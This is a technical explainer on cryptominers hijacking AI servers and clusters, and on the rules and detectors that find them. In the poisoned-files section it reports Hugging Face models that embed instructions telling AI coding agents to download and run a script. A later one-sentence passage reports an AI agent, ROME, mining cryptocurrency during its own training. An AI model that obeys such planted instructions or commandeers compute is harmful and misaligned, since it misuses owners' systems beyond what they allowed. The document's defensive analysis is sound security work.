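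Version 2.52.0 also gave Ray its first built-in login. The version came out eight days after Oligo's report, too soon for the report to have prompted the login. The login uses a token, a long secret that every node and every user's program must present. At first it was off by default. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, called this default a new flaw in an advisory and rated it 9.3 out of 10. According to Saglam, the login was still optional in August 2026.

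Ray's default has since moved closer to the researchers' position. According to Ray's documentation from mid-November 2026, version 2.59 turns the login on for clusters that a script starts on the user's own machine. In that version, an owner who starts a head node by hand without a token gets only a warning. According to a later copy of the documentation, the login is on for every cluster from version 2.61, and a head node without a token refuses to start. Owners can still turn the login off with one setting.

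This should stop the ShadowRay attackers' method on any cluster that uses the new default, because the test job would fail. Clusters on older versions remain as open as before until someone upgrades or reconfigures them. The token never expires, Ray stores it as plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the owner sets up encryption. Everyone on a cluster shares the same token, so it doesn't show who submitted a job. The maintainers still describe it as an addition to network isolation. Some platform companies now supply that isolation, including Red Hat, which builds it into the version of Ray on its OpenShift AI platform.

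### Model servers and gateways

Attackers have also targeted the programs people use to work with language models. Ollama runs a downloaded model on the owner's machine, often on a GPU. Open WebUI gives users a chat page for such models. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to OpenAI, Amazon or another provider, and it stores the keys for all of those accounts. A LiteLLM server doesn't need a GPU, because the models run elsewhere. Many of the "hijacked AI servers" described in reports had no GPU for attackers to use.

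Sysdig's *Attacker exploits misconfigured AI tool to run AI-generated payload* describes the clearest case of GPU mining through one of these programs. A Sysdig customer had accidentally put a training system online. The system ran Open WebUI with no login and gave every visitor administrator rights. Open WebUI lets administrators add "tools", Python scripts that a model can call, for example to look something up. The attacker added malicious code to the end of a standard tool template and uploaded it, and Open WebUI ran it.

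The script sent a list of the machine's GPUs to a Discord channel. It then installed XMRig to mine Monero and T-Rex, a GPU miner, which the attacker set to mine Ravencoin. It also created a service that restarted the script whenever it stopped. The service was named "ptorch_updater", which resembles the name of the AI library PyTorch. Sysdig found about $700 in the Ravencoin wallet but couldn't see the Monero wallet's balance. Shodan listed over 17,000 Open WebUI servers at the time, but Sysdig didn't know how many lacked a login.

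#### PoeLLM

A much larger campaign became public in October 2026. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, found malware it calls PoeLLM on more than 3,400 servers, according to *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026). The operation began in April, and the researchers discovered it in June when they saw a different kind of hacked server, an Ivanti Sentry mobile gateway, contact an unfamiliar machine and then start scanning for new victims.

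*Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker who, from May, scanned the internet mostly for the default network ports of LiteLLM and Gotenberg, a program that converts documents to PDF. When a scan found a vulnerable server, another machine sent it a request that made it download the malware. The infected server then mined cryptocurrency and joined in the scanning. Most of the victims were in the United States and western Europe, and most seemed to be running outdated versions of AI services such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Hundreds ran Gotenberg or Gitea, a program for managing code.

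PoeLLM is named for the way infected servers find their instructions. Malware usually has to contact a control server, and defenders can block that server once they know its address. PoeLLM's author put a poem on GitHub. The malware takes four words from fixed places in the poem and uses a built-in dictionary to convert them into four numbers, which form the control server's address. The author can move to a new server by editing the poem. Anyone without a copy of the malware sees only a poem, with no link or encrypted text to arouse suspicion.

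Black Lotus Labs thinks PoeLLM's author speaks Italian, because some of the code comments are in Italian, and is still investigating what the author has done beyond mining and scanning. PoeLLM can run any command on a victim, so it could also use the victim's models or steal its keys. Neither Kapko nor Markovic says how many victims had GPUs or how much the botnet mined, so the 3,400 servers tell us little about how much GPU time attackers get, though they are good evidence that attackers look for AI software. Ollama servers are the most likely to have GPUs, and other attackers have targeted them too. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026) describes malware that uses a fake model to plant a miner on Ollama servers.

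#### Why break into a gateway?

The PoeLLM sample that Black Lotus Labs analysed targeted a LiteLLM feature for testing connections to outside tools. The feature contains a flaw, CVE-2026-42271, that lets a logged-in user run commands on the server. Attackers can skip the login by combining it with a flaw in Starlette, a web library (Microsoft, 2026). eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* advises owners to upgrade to LiteLLM 1.84.0 or later.

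Microsoft investigated a break-in that probably began this way. The intruder first copied the gateway's keys and passwords, before any mining. The intruder then downloaded a disguised program, looked for rival miners, and changed a setting that affects only the CPU and speeds up Monero mining. Finally, the intruder used a stolen database password to copy records that could include the company's keys for model providers and the keys it had issued to its own users.

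Those keys may well have been worth more than the mining, since a thief can sell access to the models they unlock. In another of Microsoft's cases, the intruder installed no miner and instead altered RAGFlow, a program that lets language models answer questions from a company's documents. Whenever someone added a key for a model provider, the altered program sent the intruder a copy.

Darktrace, a British security company, reported a simpler case in July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026), the hijacked machine was a rented Amazon server named "LiteLLM-Proxy", which had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides hosted AI models. On 12 June the server downloaded 3.42 megabytes from an unfamiliar address, apparently an archive containing XMRig. Minutes later it began connecting repeatedly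 to a mining pool. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the server was soon offline.

How the intruder got in is unknown. The server accepted SSH connections from anywhere on the internet, and Darktrace saw many short connection attempts that looked like password guessing, but it couldn't show that any had succeeded. Darktrace also found no link to the known LiteLLM flaws. It had only network records, not records from the server itself, so it couldn't confirm how the miner ran.

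The next day, someone used a different account belonging to the same customer to try to list and run Bedrock models from an address in Vietnam, but the attempts failed. Darktrace says it has no evidence that the two events were one attack that moved from mining to stealing model access.

The case has attracted attention because of Bedrock, but the intruder got only the processor of one rented server. The miner could not have used the chips behind Bedrock, which run in Amazon's own systems and only process requests to models. Sean Malone, security chief of another company, BeyondTrust, told SiliconANGLE that without the AI branding it was a pattern familiar since at least 2018. That seems right about the method, but as Malone also says, the case differs in what else an intruder could have reached from that server.

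### Dashboards, cloud keys and poisoned files

Kubernetes has the same weakness as Ray when an owner leaves a console open, as Tesla did. Kubeflow, a set of tools for running machine-learning work on Kubernetes, has a dashboard where users start coding sessions and training runs. Anyone who can reach it without a login can start a container of their choice, including one that runs a miner, and can often request GPUs for it. The scheduler then finds a free machine and starts the container.

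Microsoft's third case involved Kestra, which runs sequences of automated tasks. The intruder probably used a flaw to bypass its login, then created a task containing only a script. Kestra ran the script, which downloaded XMRig, renamed it and started it. Kestra also had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that ran its containers. The intruder used this access to read the settings of other containers on the machine. Owners often keep passwords in these settings.

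A hijacker with a stolen cloud key can start new machines and doesn't need to find an existing cluster. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* reports a campaign, begun on 2 November 2025, in which attackers used stolen Amazon credentials to mine on Amazon's rented servers and its container service.

Hijackers can also use stolen machines for work other than mining. Securitricks' *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (2026) summarises a case in which an intruder found Amazon credentials in storage that the owner had left open to the public. The intruder gained administrator rights within minutes, used the victim's access to Bedrock models, and started GPU machines, possibly to train a model. This is one of the few reported cases in which a hijacker may have wanted GPUs for AI work, but that purpose is a guess, and the summary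 contains no evidence that any training took place.

Attackers also poison files so that victims download the malware themselves. AI developers install many packages written by strangers and download models from public sites, often straight onto machines with GPUs. In November 2026, the security firm malspark found five malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest such site, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The models had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two had a remote-control program for Windows attached to the end of the model file. The other three contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script.

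None of the five is known to have carried a miner, and a Windows program wouldn't work on a typical GPU cluster, which runs Linux. But the case shows that a model file can deliver malware, and that malware could be a miner. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't stop this, because a user inside the network starts the download.

### People who already have access

An insider can skip all of these steps. In the best-documented case, people with physical access to computers at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro used them to mine Bitcoin and Monero. Coutinho, Pires and colleagues (2021) studied security alerts there from January and February 2018 in *Crypto-Hotwire*. They call the practice "crypto-hotwire", after the theft of electricity by bypassing a meter.

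The university counted 144 mining alerts in those two months, but many were repeats. The monitoring system reset every midnight and then reported the same computers again, about six or seven times a day. Coutinho and colleagues estimate that only about three machines were mining, and these were ordinary desktops without powerful GPUs. The university also had problems with worms and network attacks in the same period, so insiders may not account for every alert.

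The evidence against an insider is strong in one case. The browser history on a university computer showed that a user had visited the websites of two mining pools, logged in and left the computer running. The user had left a file containing the login details for the pools, so investigators could see when each mining session had started and ended. They noticed the mining only because the computer kept visiting the pools' websites. In a laboratory test, machines that were mining produced no more network traffic than ordinary desktops.

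Staff reinstalled the software on some of the machines on 24 January, but the mining was back on the 25th. A clean installation removes an outsider's malware and may close the security hole they used, but it doesn't stop an insider who can sit down at the computer again the next day.

Three of the slowest machines would have earned only about 0.27 reais a day, less than ten US cents. A node with eight H100s would have earned roughly $67 to $94 a day from Pearl in November 2026, so a cluster user has a much stronger motive. Coutinho and colleagues cite press reports of students mining at other universities, including one who mined Dogecoin on a London university's computers in 2014. These cases make insider mining on GPU clusters plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

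An insider would submit a miner to the cluster's scheduler like any other job, and only the job's purpose would break the rules. The insider would be easier to identify than an outsider, but a job called "training" would look normal coming from a researcher who often trains models. Coutinho and colleagues even suggest that a university might mine on its own idle computers to raise money.

An AI agent can be in the same position as a human insider, as when one called ROME mined cryptocurrency during its own training.

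Private networks and login tokens, the remedies at issue in the dispute over Ray, don't stop someone who is authorized to use the cluster. Ray also doesn't isolate one user's jobs from another's or control what each user may do. If 20 researchers share a cluster and a token, any of them can submit a miner, and Ray's login won't show which one did it.

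## Process names, command lines and programs run from temporary directories

Whether the hijacker is an outsider or a researcher with a valid account, the miner has to start as a program on one of the nodes, and the operating system can record that. This includes GPU miners, because code on a GPU needs an ordinary CPU process to load it and give it work. Defenders search the records for signs of a miner, such as a known file, a familiar name or an unusual location. Attackers can change most of these signs, some very easily. The miners in the cases below ran on CPUs, but a GPU miner would leave much the same signs.

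### What the kernel sees when a program starts

Starting a program on Linux takes two steps. An existing process, the parent, makes a copy of itself. The copy then asks the kernel to replace its contents with a program from a file, using a system call named execve. At that moment the kernel has several facts that can help to identify a miner:

- the path of the program's file
- the process name, which the kernel takes from the file's name and cuts to 15 characters
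- the arguments, which are the words after the program's name on the command line
- the parent process
- the user whose permissions the program will have
- the isolation settings of the process, from which a sensor can work out its container

The audit system included in most versions of Linux can log these facts whenever a system call matches a rule an administrator has set, but its records don't name containers. Newer sensors often use eBPF, a Linux feature that checks small programs and runs them inside the kernel. One of these programs runs at each execve call and copies out the details. Falco, an open-source sensor, can work this way. According to KubeDojo's tutorial *Module 6.2*, Falco then adds the container and Kubernetes details and checks the event against a list of rules.

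These records are useful because a process can change its own name and arguments later. Mertens (2026), in *Linux Process Name Masquerading*, wrote a test program that posed as a kernel worker, one of the background tasks that Linux runs for itself. The program changed its name in both places where Linux stores it, so the standard commands for listing processes showed the false name. An eBPF sensor called Kunai still had the original command line, the path of the real file and the parent process. It had no hash of the file, which it reported as not found.

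A sensor has no start record for a miner that was already running when the owner installed the sensor. A kernel rootkit can also interfere with the data a sensor collects.

### File hashes

The most precise sign is the hash of the program's file. If it matches the hash of a known miner, the file is almost certainly that miner, whatever its name or location. But changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different hash.

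Some attackers give each victim a different file. Wiz's *CPU_HU* describes a campaign against PostgreSQL database servers with weak passwords. The attacker added each victim's settings to the end of the malware's files, which gave them a different hash on every server. Wiz found three wallets with about 550 mining machines each, so hashes from one victim would have been little help to more than 1,500 others. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* reports that NadMesh, a botnet that searches for AI services such as Ollama, adds random padding to each build to change its hash.

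Rebuilding a program also helps it get past antivirus software. In June 2026 Trend Micro reported a mining campaign against Langflow, a tool for building applications on language models. When an earlier version of the malware appeared in 2024, 31 of 66 antivirus engines flagged it, but only 4 of 66 flagged the 2026 version.

That attacker was less careful with the miner. Both versions of the malware downloaded it in an archive and checked the archive against the same hash, so the miner had not changed in 22 months. A defender with the miner's hash could have recognised it throughout that time. Checking hashes is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and attackers do reuse files, but finding no match is weak evidence that a program is safe.

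### Process names

One rule in Falco's *Default Rules* compares the name of each new process with a list of common miners. This catches attackers who don't rename anything. There seem to be plenty of them, since the Langflow malware also finds rival miners by name and kills a long list of them. The list includes "kthreaddi", a disguise that adds one letter to the name of the real kernel thread kthreadd.

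Renaming a miner takes almost no skill, and the ShadowRay 2.0 attackers renamed theirs to look like Python. In the PostgreSQL campaign, the malware used the name of the database's own server process, "postmaster", and ran with the command line of a "replication launcher". The genuine process is a "logical replication launcher", but few administrators would notice the difference.

A list of bad names doesn't catch these disguises, but a defender can check whether a process's name matches its program file. A process called "ssh" should run from the directory where the system keeps its ssh program. Sandfly Security also compares the name with the command line and with the memory map, a list of the files the process has loaded. All three normally agree. In Sandfly's example of a program run from memory, the process name was "3", left over from the way the program had started.

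### Words on the command line

Many miners take the pool's address as a command-line argument, often with a prefix that specifies the Stratum protocol. One Falco rule looks for four such prefixes, including "stratum+tcp". A training job's command line would not normally contain one, so false alarms should be rare, although an administrator searching a log for that phrase could trigger the rule. Defenders can also search command lines for known pool names and wallet addresses.

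Falco's maintainers warn that attackers can generally bypass this kind of rule "quite easily". An attacker can build the address into the miner or have the miner read it from a settings file. The miner in the PostgreSQL campaign used a settings file whose name was three dots, which is easy to overlook in a list of files.

Falco doesn't load its miner-name or Stratum rules unless the owner installs them separately. By the project's count in July 2025, Falco had 90 rules and shipped with the 25 that its maintainers consider stable. The stable set includes rules that work even if the defender knows nothing about the miner. They detect programs that start from shared memory, exist only in memory or were not in the container's original image.

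### Temporary directories

An intruder who breaks in through a model server often has only that server's permissions, so they can't save the miner in the directories where Linux keeps installed programs. They can save it in /tmp, /var/tmp or /dev/shm, which any user can write to.

/dev/shm is shared memory, so files there never reach the disk and may escape a disk scan, as Detection.FYI's *Process Execution From Shared Memory Directory* points out. They also disappear when the machine restarts. Files in /var/tmp survive a restart, and the Langflow attacker kept the malware there. NadMesh puts copies in all three temporary directories, so that removing one copy is not enough.

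Installed software seldom runs from temporary directories, so a program launched from one is worth investigating. But an attacker can usually write files elsewhere, such as in a user's home directory or a cluster's shared storage. In the PostgreSQL campaign, the attacker could use the database's own data directory.

Published rules for these directories have gaps:

- Falco's stable rule covers /dev/shm but not /tmp or /var/tmp.
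- An older rule, Elastic's *Binary Executed from Shared Memory Directory*, covers only programs that root runs. It would miss a miner running under an ordinary account.
- Elastic's *Suspicious Interactive Process Execution Detected via Defend for Containers* (2026) covers eight directories, including all three above. However, it applies only to interactive processes, such as those a person starts from a terminal, so it could miss a miner that a script starts.

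Falco's rule also has a less obvious weakness, which is that it identifies the program partly by the field proc.exe. In version 0.29, Falco's *Supported Fields for Conditions and Outputs* defined this field as the first command-line argument, "usually the executable name or a custom one". Whoever starts the program can set that argument to a false name. Falco can also record the file path that the kernel used, which is more reliable.

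### Deleted files and programs that exist only in memory

A Linux program keeps running after someone deletes its file, because the system keeps the contents until the last process using them ends. Some miners delete their own files so that a search of the disk won't find them. But Linux gives every ordinary process a link to its program file, and Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_exe(5)* explains that the link contains the word "(deleted)" once the file is gone. A defender can search for that word and, while the process is running, can usually copy the program out through the link.

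Routine software updates cause false alarms, because when an update replaces a running program's file, the program's `/proc/<pid>/exe` link shows "(deleted)" until the program restarts. The record of a program's start can't show that its file was deleted afterward, so someone has to check the link later.

A program can also run from a file that exists only in memory, which a process creates with the system call memfd_create. The PostgreSQL attacker ran the miner this way. Falco's rule for this can raise an alert as soon as the program starts, because the kernel has a record of what kind of file it came from. A few legitimate programs also run from memory, including some container software that has done so to protect itself from tampering, so Falco lets the owner list exceptions.

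Reports often call both methods "fileless", but they need different checks. Falco's memory-only rule wouldn't catch a miner that starts from a normal file and then deletes it. It also wouldn't catch a miner run from /dev/shm, because that file has an ordinary path even though its contents are in memory.

### Programs missing from the container's image

A container starts from an image, which is a fixed set of files. Files added later normally go into a separate writable layer. One of Falco's stable rules raises an alert when a program stored in that layer starts. Of the signs covered so far, this is the hardest for an intruder to avoid, because renaming the miner, changing its hash or moving it to another directory in the same layer does not prevent the alert.

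Sysdig notes that the rule works only with overlayfs, a common way of combining a container's layers. The rule will probably miss files on volumes attached from outside, such as the cluster's shared storage, because they are not in the writable layer. It will probably also miss programs in /dev/shm, which is normally a separate file system. Falco's maintainers recommend considering the two rules together.

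An attacker who can choose the image can avoid the rule by including the miner from the start. An attacker can also write the miner as a script in a language that the image already contains, such as Python, so that the program that starts is the image's own copy of Python.

False alarms are also likely on a research cluster. Falco's description mentions administrators who add tools to a running container to debug it. Researchers would also set off the rule by installing a package inside their container and running a program from it.

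### Building a rule for temporary directories

In plain words, the simplest rule has two conditions:

```
ALERT when
  a program starts
  AND its file is in /tmp, /var/tmp or /dev/shm
```

This rule would probably raise alerts all day on a busy GPU cluster, because package installers, build tools and some legitimate AI tools run code from temporary directories. Falco's rule descriptions often include warnings about noise but no false positive rates, so an owner has to test the rule on the cluster's normal workload before relying on it.

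The parent process helps distinguish miners from legitimate programs. A database or model server has little reason to start a program from /tmp, whereas an installer often does. The immediate parent may not be enough, because an intruder often uses the server to open a shell and starts the miner from there. The rule should check the whole chain of parents, which Kunai records. This doesn't work well for Ray, because a miner submitted as a Ray job has the same parents as a training run.

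The account running a process can also help detect hijacking. A service account belongs to a piece of software and normally runs the same few programs, so an unfamiliar program is more suspicious there than under a researcher's account, which may run almost anything.

Attackers often start a miner within seconds of downloading it, so the file's age is another clue. Cisco has a sensor field for the time between the last change to a program's contents and the start of the process. However, the file's owner can set that modification time to any date. Linux also keeps a change time, which the owner can't set directly. Datadog and Falco can both report the change time.

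With these conditions, the rule becomes:

```
ALERT when
  a program starts
  AND its file is in /tmp, /var/tmp or /dev/shm
  AND NOT (an approved installer or build tool started it
           AND the user is allowed to use that tool)
  AND (a model server, database or scheduled task
           is among its parents
       OR the user is a service account
       OR the file changed less than 10 minutes ago)
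```

The ten-minute limit is arbitrary. The owner should identify approved tools by their full path, because an attacker can copy a name. The rule detects a miner that an intruder downloads through Ollama and runs immediately. It also detects the same miner if a scheduled task restarts it a week later, when the file is no longer new.

The rule still raises a false alarm when a researcher compiles a small test program in /tmp and runs it by hand, and it misses an insider who leaves a miner there for an hour before starting it from a terminal. Removing the age condition would prevent the false alarm, but the rule would then also miss an outsider who runs a newly downloaded program from a researcher's stolen account.

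### Akamai's miner disguised as a kernel worker

In May 2026 Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reported an attack on a decoy Ollama server. The attacker sent requests to create a new model, with instructions to download and run a script. The attack then went as follows:

1. The script saved a program in /dev/shm, ran it and wiped the file.
2. The program put a hidden copy of itself in the same directory.
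3. It added two more programs there. "kworker-run" was the miner XMRig, and "kworker-main" was a 21-megabyte program that handled the network traffic.
4. The main process changed its name to "kworker-main", to look like a kernel worker.
5. XMRig began mining Monero, with a limit of 50% on its CPU use.
6. A scheduled task checked every 15 minutes whether the miner was running, and restarted the malware if it wasn't.

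The miner sent its traffic to a proxy on the same machine, which passed it through a peer-to-peer network. Defenders therefore had no single pool address to block. The CPU limit would also help the miner avoid alarms that go off only when a processor is fully busy.

Giving a miner the name of a kernel worker makes it easier to find, because the kernel creates real workers without loading a program file from disk. A process that has a kernel worker's name and a program file is therefore not a real kernel worker. Elastic's *Executable Masquerading as Kernel Process* rule checks for this combination when a process starts, and Elastic rates a match as high severity.

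Another check is the process's memory map, which should be empty for a real kernel thread, according to APNIC's *Detecting Linux kernel process masquerading with command line forensics* (2020). The ordinary process list can be enough to spot a fake. In Mertens's test, the real kernel workers belonged to root and showed no memory use, while the fake one belonged to an ordinary user and was using about 1.4 megabytes.

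The most reliable way to tell whether a process is a kernel thread is to check for a flag that the kernel sets on its own threads. In a 2018 discussion on the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer recommended the flag and called checking for an empty program link the "second best option". One problem is that a monitoring tool may lack permission to read the link, and a badly written one could mistake that for an empty link.

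Elastic's rule would also miss a program that starts under another name and changes it to "kworker" later, because the rule checks the name only when the process starts. The attacker Akamai described gave the files themselves false names, so the rule should have caught them. The table applies each sign to Akamai's description of the malware and does not report test results.

| Sign | Would it catch this miner? |
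|---|---|
| File hash | Only if the attacker reuses a file whose hash the defender has |
| List of miner names | No |
| Pool address on the command line | Not from a list of pools, though a Stratum prefix would match if the attacker used one |
| Start from a temporary directory | Yes |
| Deleted program file | Possibly, if the first download is still running when somebody checks |
| Memory-only file | No, because the programs had ordinary paths in /dev/shm |
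| Program missing from the container's image | Probably not, because /dev/shm is normally outside the image's layers |
| Kernel worker with a program file | Yes |

Akamai rightly emphasises that the peer-to-peer traffic is hard to block. On the server itself, simple checks of the process's name and the directory it ran from would have found the miner, regardless of its CPU limit or the route its traffic took. However, an attacker could easily evade both checks by giving the miner an unremarkable name and running it from an ordinary directory.

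The server was a decoy, so the case doesn't show how many real Ollama servers the attacker reached. The malware added an entry to root's list of scheduled tasks, which would normally work only if Ollama was running as root. Running Ollama under a restricted account should stop that step, but not the mining.

### The miner that hid behind ordinary users

Security teams often watch root more closely than other accounts. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Group-IB described attackers who gained root access and then went back to ordinary accounts, which Mascellino (2026) calls "a deliberate downgrade" in *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts*.

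The attackers used a standard account to get in through a trusted outside organisation's connection, and then became root. Linux commonly lets root switch to another user without that user's password, and the attackers used this to set up scheduled tasks under several low-privileged accounts. If the victim cleaned up only the root account, these tasks would bring the miner back.

The miner was a modified version of XMRig. It deleted its own file after starting and could take the name of a legitimate program such as ssh. Its pool details were encoded inside the miner itself, so searching the command line for a pool address could easily miss it. The attackers also stopped the machine's logging services and tampered with its login records.

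A rule that covers only root would miss this miner. A check of the program link should find it, because the link would show a deleted file, whereas a real ssh process normally runs from a file in a system directory. The temporary-directory rule is less certain to find it. Group-IB found that the miner created a lock file in /tmp to stop a second copy from starting, but doesn't say which directory the miner itself started from.

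Rapid switching from root to several standard accounts is another sign, and Group-IB recommends an alert for it. Linux's audit system gives each process a login ID, which normally stays the same when a user switches to another account. If processes from five accounts share a login ID, one person probably started them. This works less well for scheduled tasks, which usually get the login ID of the account they run under. For those, defenders can look for new tasks on accounts that have never had any.

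These records are of little use if the intruder can delete them, so the sensor has to send them to another machine as it collects them. Group-IB recommends the same for logs. Its account mentions thousands of hijacked machines but gives no count of victims, so the size of the campaign is unclear.

This disguise could work especially well on a shared research cluster. Such clusters may have hundreds of accounts, some unused for months, and it is normal for users to run a processor at full power for days. Even without a disguise, a researcher who runs a Python miner from a home directory would set off none of the rules above unless the command line contained a pool address.

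## Detectors trained on system calls and processor counters

A miner that sets off none of these rules still has to hash constantly and report its results to a pool. Several research groups have trained detectors to recognise this behaviour from either the system calls a program makes or counts of events inside the processor. Both kinds have scored above 95% in published tests, but those tests mostly involved CPU miners and a few ordinary programs. Even a small error rate also produces many false alarms on a busy cluster.

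### Why behaviour is harder to disguise

Changing how a miner hashes is much harder than renaming the miner, because the coin's network accepts only results from its own algorithm. Sermchaiwong (2025), in *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining*, calls repetitive computation an intrinsic property of proof of work. The miner's reports to its pool are easier to disguise, since an attacker can encrypt them, send them through a proxy or alter the protocol.

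Sermchaiwong notes that an attacker can also distort the measurements without changing the algorithm, by slowing the miner down or running unrelated work at the same time. Both reduce the attacker's income, but the loss may be worth it if the miner runs for longer before it is caught. A miner running at quarter speed for 30 days earns as much as one running at full speed that the owner stops after seven and a half days.

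### How CryptoGuard works

CryptoGuard, which Park and colleagues built for Linux cloud servers, looks for miners by their system calls. Hashing is arithmetic, which a program can do without system calls, but CPU miners make them for other tasks. XMRig often calls sched_yield, which gives up the processor so another program can run. Sysrv, a family of mining malware that spreads as a botnet, often calls rt_sigaction, which sets how a program responds to signals such as a request to stop.

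Storing every call from every process would take a lot of memory, so CryptoGuard first looks for suspicious machines and then for suspicious processes on them:

1. An eBPF program notes each system call as it begins, with the name and ID of the process.
2. A small table on each host counts the calls of each type from all processes together.
3. A neural network on a central server examines how these counts change over time and estimates whether the host is running a miner.
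4. If it probably is, CryptoGuard takes the sequence of calls that each process made in the last 30, 60 or 90 seconds. This is called a sliding window, because old calls drop out as new ones arrive.
5. A second neural network classes each process as benign, a miner of the XMRig type or a miner of the Sysrv type.
6. CryptoGuard checks for supporting evidence, such as a scheduled task that restarts the suspect. It can then cut off the process's network connection, block some of its system calls or kill it, and delete its file and the task.

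The last step matters because 40 of the 123 miners in the test used Linux's task scheduler to restart themselves. Detection takes about 85 seconds, including 70 seconds to collect data.

The table in step 2 is a Count-Min Sketch, a way of keeping approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory. Each row $i$ has its own hash function $h_i$, which assigns every type of system call $s$ to a column. When a call occurs, the program adds one to its column in every row. Two types of call may share a column, which can make a count too high but never too low, so the best estimate is the smallest:

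$$\hat{f}(s) = \min_i C[i][h_i(s)]$$

This may be more complicated than necessary. The largest table tested had three rows of 272 columns, or 816 counters, but Park and colleagues give an example that tracks 100 types of call, and a plain list of 100 counters would hold exact totals for those. Most of the saving probably comes from counting per host instead of per process.

### The test on 123 miners

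Park and colleagues measured CryptoGuard with F1, a score that combines two others. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of miners that the detector catches. F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With a 30-second window, for example, one version of the second classifier had a precision of 97.76% and a recall of 93.57% for XMRig-type miners. Its F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high, was 95.62%.

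The researchers started with 139 samples of mining malware from 2021, of which 123 ran on their virtual machines. For comparison, they ran five common server programs (Apache, Tomcat, Nginx, Redis and MySQL) under heavy load. CryptoGuard's average F1 was 96.12% for finding suspicious hosts and 92.26% for finding the miners on them.

Each of those figures is an average for two kinds of neural network. On the second task, one kind scored 87.86% and the other 96.67%. On the first task, a random forest, a much simpler classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 95.5%, almost as high as the neural networks.

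CryptoGuard also beat three earlier detectors, which the researchers rebuilt from published descriptions because the code wasn't available. A rule that flagged any process using more than 10% of a CPU caught at most 81.2% of XMRig-type samples. A neural network trained on CPU use caught at most 87.65% of Sysrv samples. The third detector, which also used system calls, came closest. Its better version caught an average of 92.67% of miners, compared with about 95% for CryptoGuard's better version.

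The test was easier than real use would be. The researchers recorded each program for five minutes, trained the first classifier on the first 168 seconds and tested it on the last 90. Every miner and server program in the test was therefore also in the training data. The scores show that the classifier can recognise a familiar miner a few minutes later, but they don't show whether it would recognise a new one. The range of miners was also narrow, since 100 of the 123 belonged to the Sysrv family. None of the benign programs resembled a training job.

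The reported CPU overhead of 0.06% comes from a nearly idle machine, whose CPU use rose from 0.29% to 0.35% when monitoring began. When the researchers put the server programs under load, monitoring raised those programs' CPU use by an average of 10.97%. The second figure is a better guide to the overhead on a busy node, which makes many more system calls to record.

CryptoGuard kills every process with the miner's name, because some miners keep changing their process IDs. This could cause trouble on an AI cluster. The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers gave their miner a name like Python's, and killing every process called "python" would end most training jobs on the node. Park and colleagues argue that the check for supporting evidence makes this unlikely and that owners can exempt common programs, but exempting Python would also exempt a miner that had taken its name.

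The design also assumes that the malware only mines and doesn't, for instance, try to gain administrator rights, because other security tools should notice that. But in several of the cases described earlier, the intruders had root access, which would let them switch off the sensor. CryptoGuard covers only x86 processors, and some of Nvidia's newer AI servers use Arm processors. A miner could also split its system calls among several processes. The count for the whole host would still include them all, but the second classifier might not recognise any one process as a miner.

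### Counting events inside the processor

The other approach uses hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as completed instructions and failed attempts to find data in the cache. Programmers normally use them to find out why code is slow. A miner runs the same algorithm over and over, so it produces a steady and distinctive mix of events.

In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) tested detecting mining from processor counters on two laptops with different Intel processors. They mined 11 coins, each with a different algorithm, and ran 11 other demanding tasks, including video encoding, 3D rendering, a molecular simulation and a computer game. An earlier detector for cloud systems, which they cite, also looked for mining outside the browser, but their test covered an unusually wide range of coins.

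For each sample, the researchers recorded 28 kinds of event ten times a second for 30 seconds, giving 8,400 readings. The kernel, not the processor, counts a few of these events, such as switches between programs. The researchers reduced the readings to 336 statistics, such as the mean and variance of each event, and gave them to a random forest classifier. They collected 50 samples of each coin and task on each laptop, then trained the classifier on 90% of the samples and tested it on the rest. They did this ten times.

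The average F1 was 1.000 on one laptop and 0.999 on the other. Five-second samples worked nearly as well. When trained on one Bitcoin mining program, the classifier also recognised two others, with an overall F1 of at least 0.997. This supports the idea that the pattern comes from the mining algorithm rather than the particular program.

But the pattern also depends on the processor. A profile from one laptop worked on another machine with the same processor model but not on a machine with a different one. A cluster with four processor models would need four sets of training data, and new ones after each upgrade.

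Some cluster administrators have considered a simpler detector, which flags a job when its count of certain instructions passes a threshold. *Misuse*, a wiki page hosted by RWTH Aachen University in Germany, proposes this because miners often use instructions that are uncommon in other cluster work. Legitimate software may use the same instructions, so the page suggests a list of exempt users and applications. A user's exemption would also cover a hijacker who had stolen that user's account. The page does not settle how to collect the counts.

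### Throttled miners

Gangwal and colleagues let their miners use every available CPU, assuming that an attacker wants to mine as fast as possible. Many attackers don't; the miner that Akamai found, for example, was limited to 50%. Park and colleagues later tested miners running below full speed, with results given as F1 scores.

| Miner's CPU use | CryptoGuard | Earlier system-call detector | Detector trained on CPU use |
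|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 98.15% | 90.94% | 33.33% |
| 25% | 97.67% | 90.23% | 33.33% |
| 50% | 98.34% | 91.46% | 98.00% |
| 75% | 98.13% | 91.40% | 98.00% |

The detector trained on CPU use worked well until the miner dropped to 25%, and then it failed completely, scoring 33.33%. A detector that gave every process the same label would average that score if half the processes were miners. The two system-call detectors hardly changed, presumably because a slower miner still makes the same kinds of call in much the same order.

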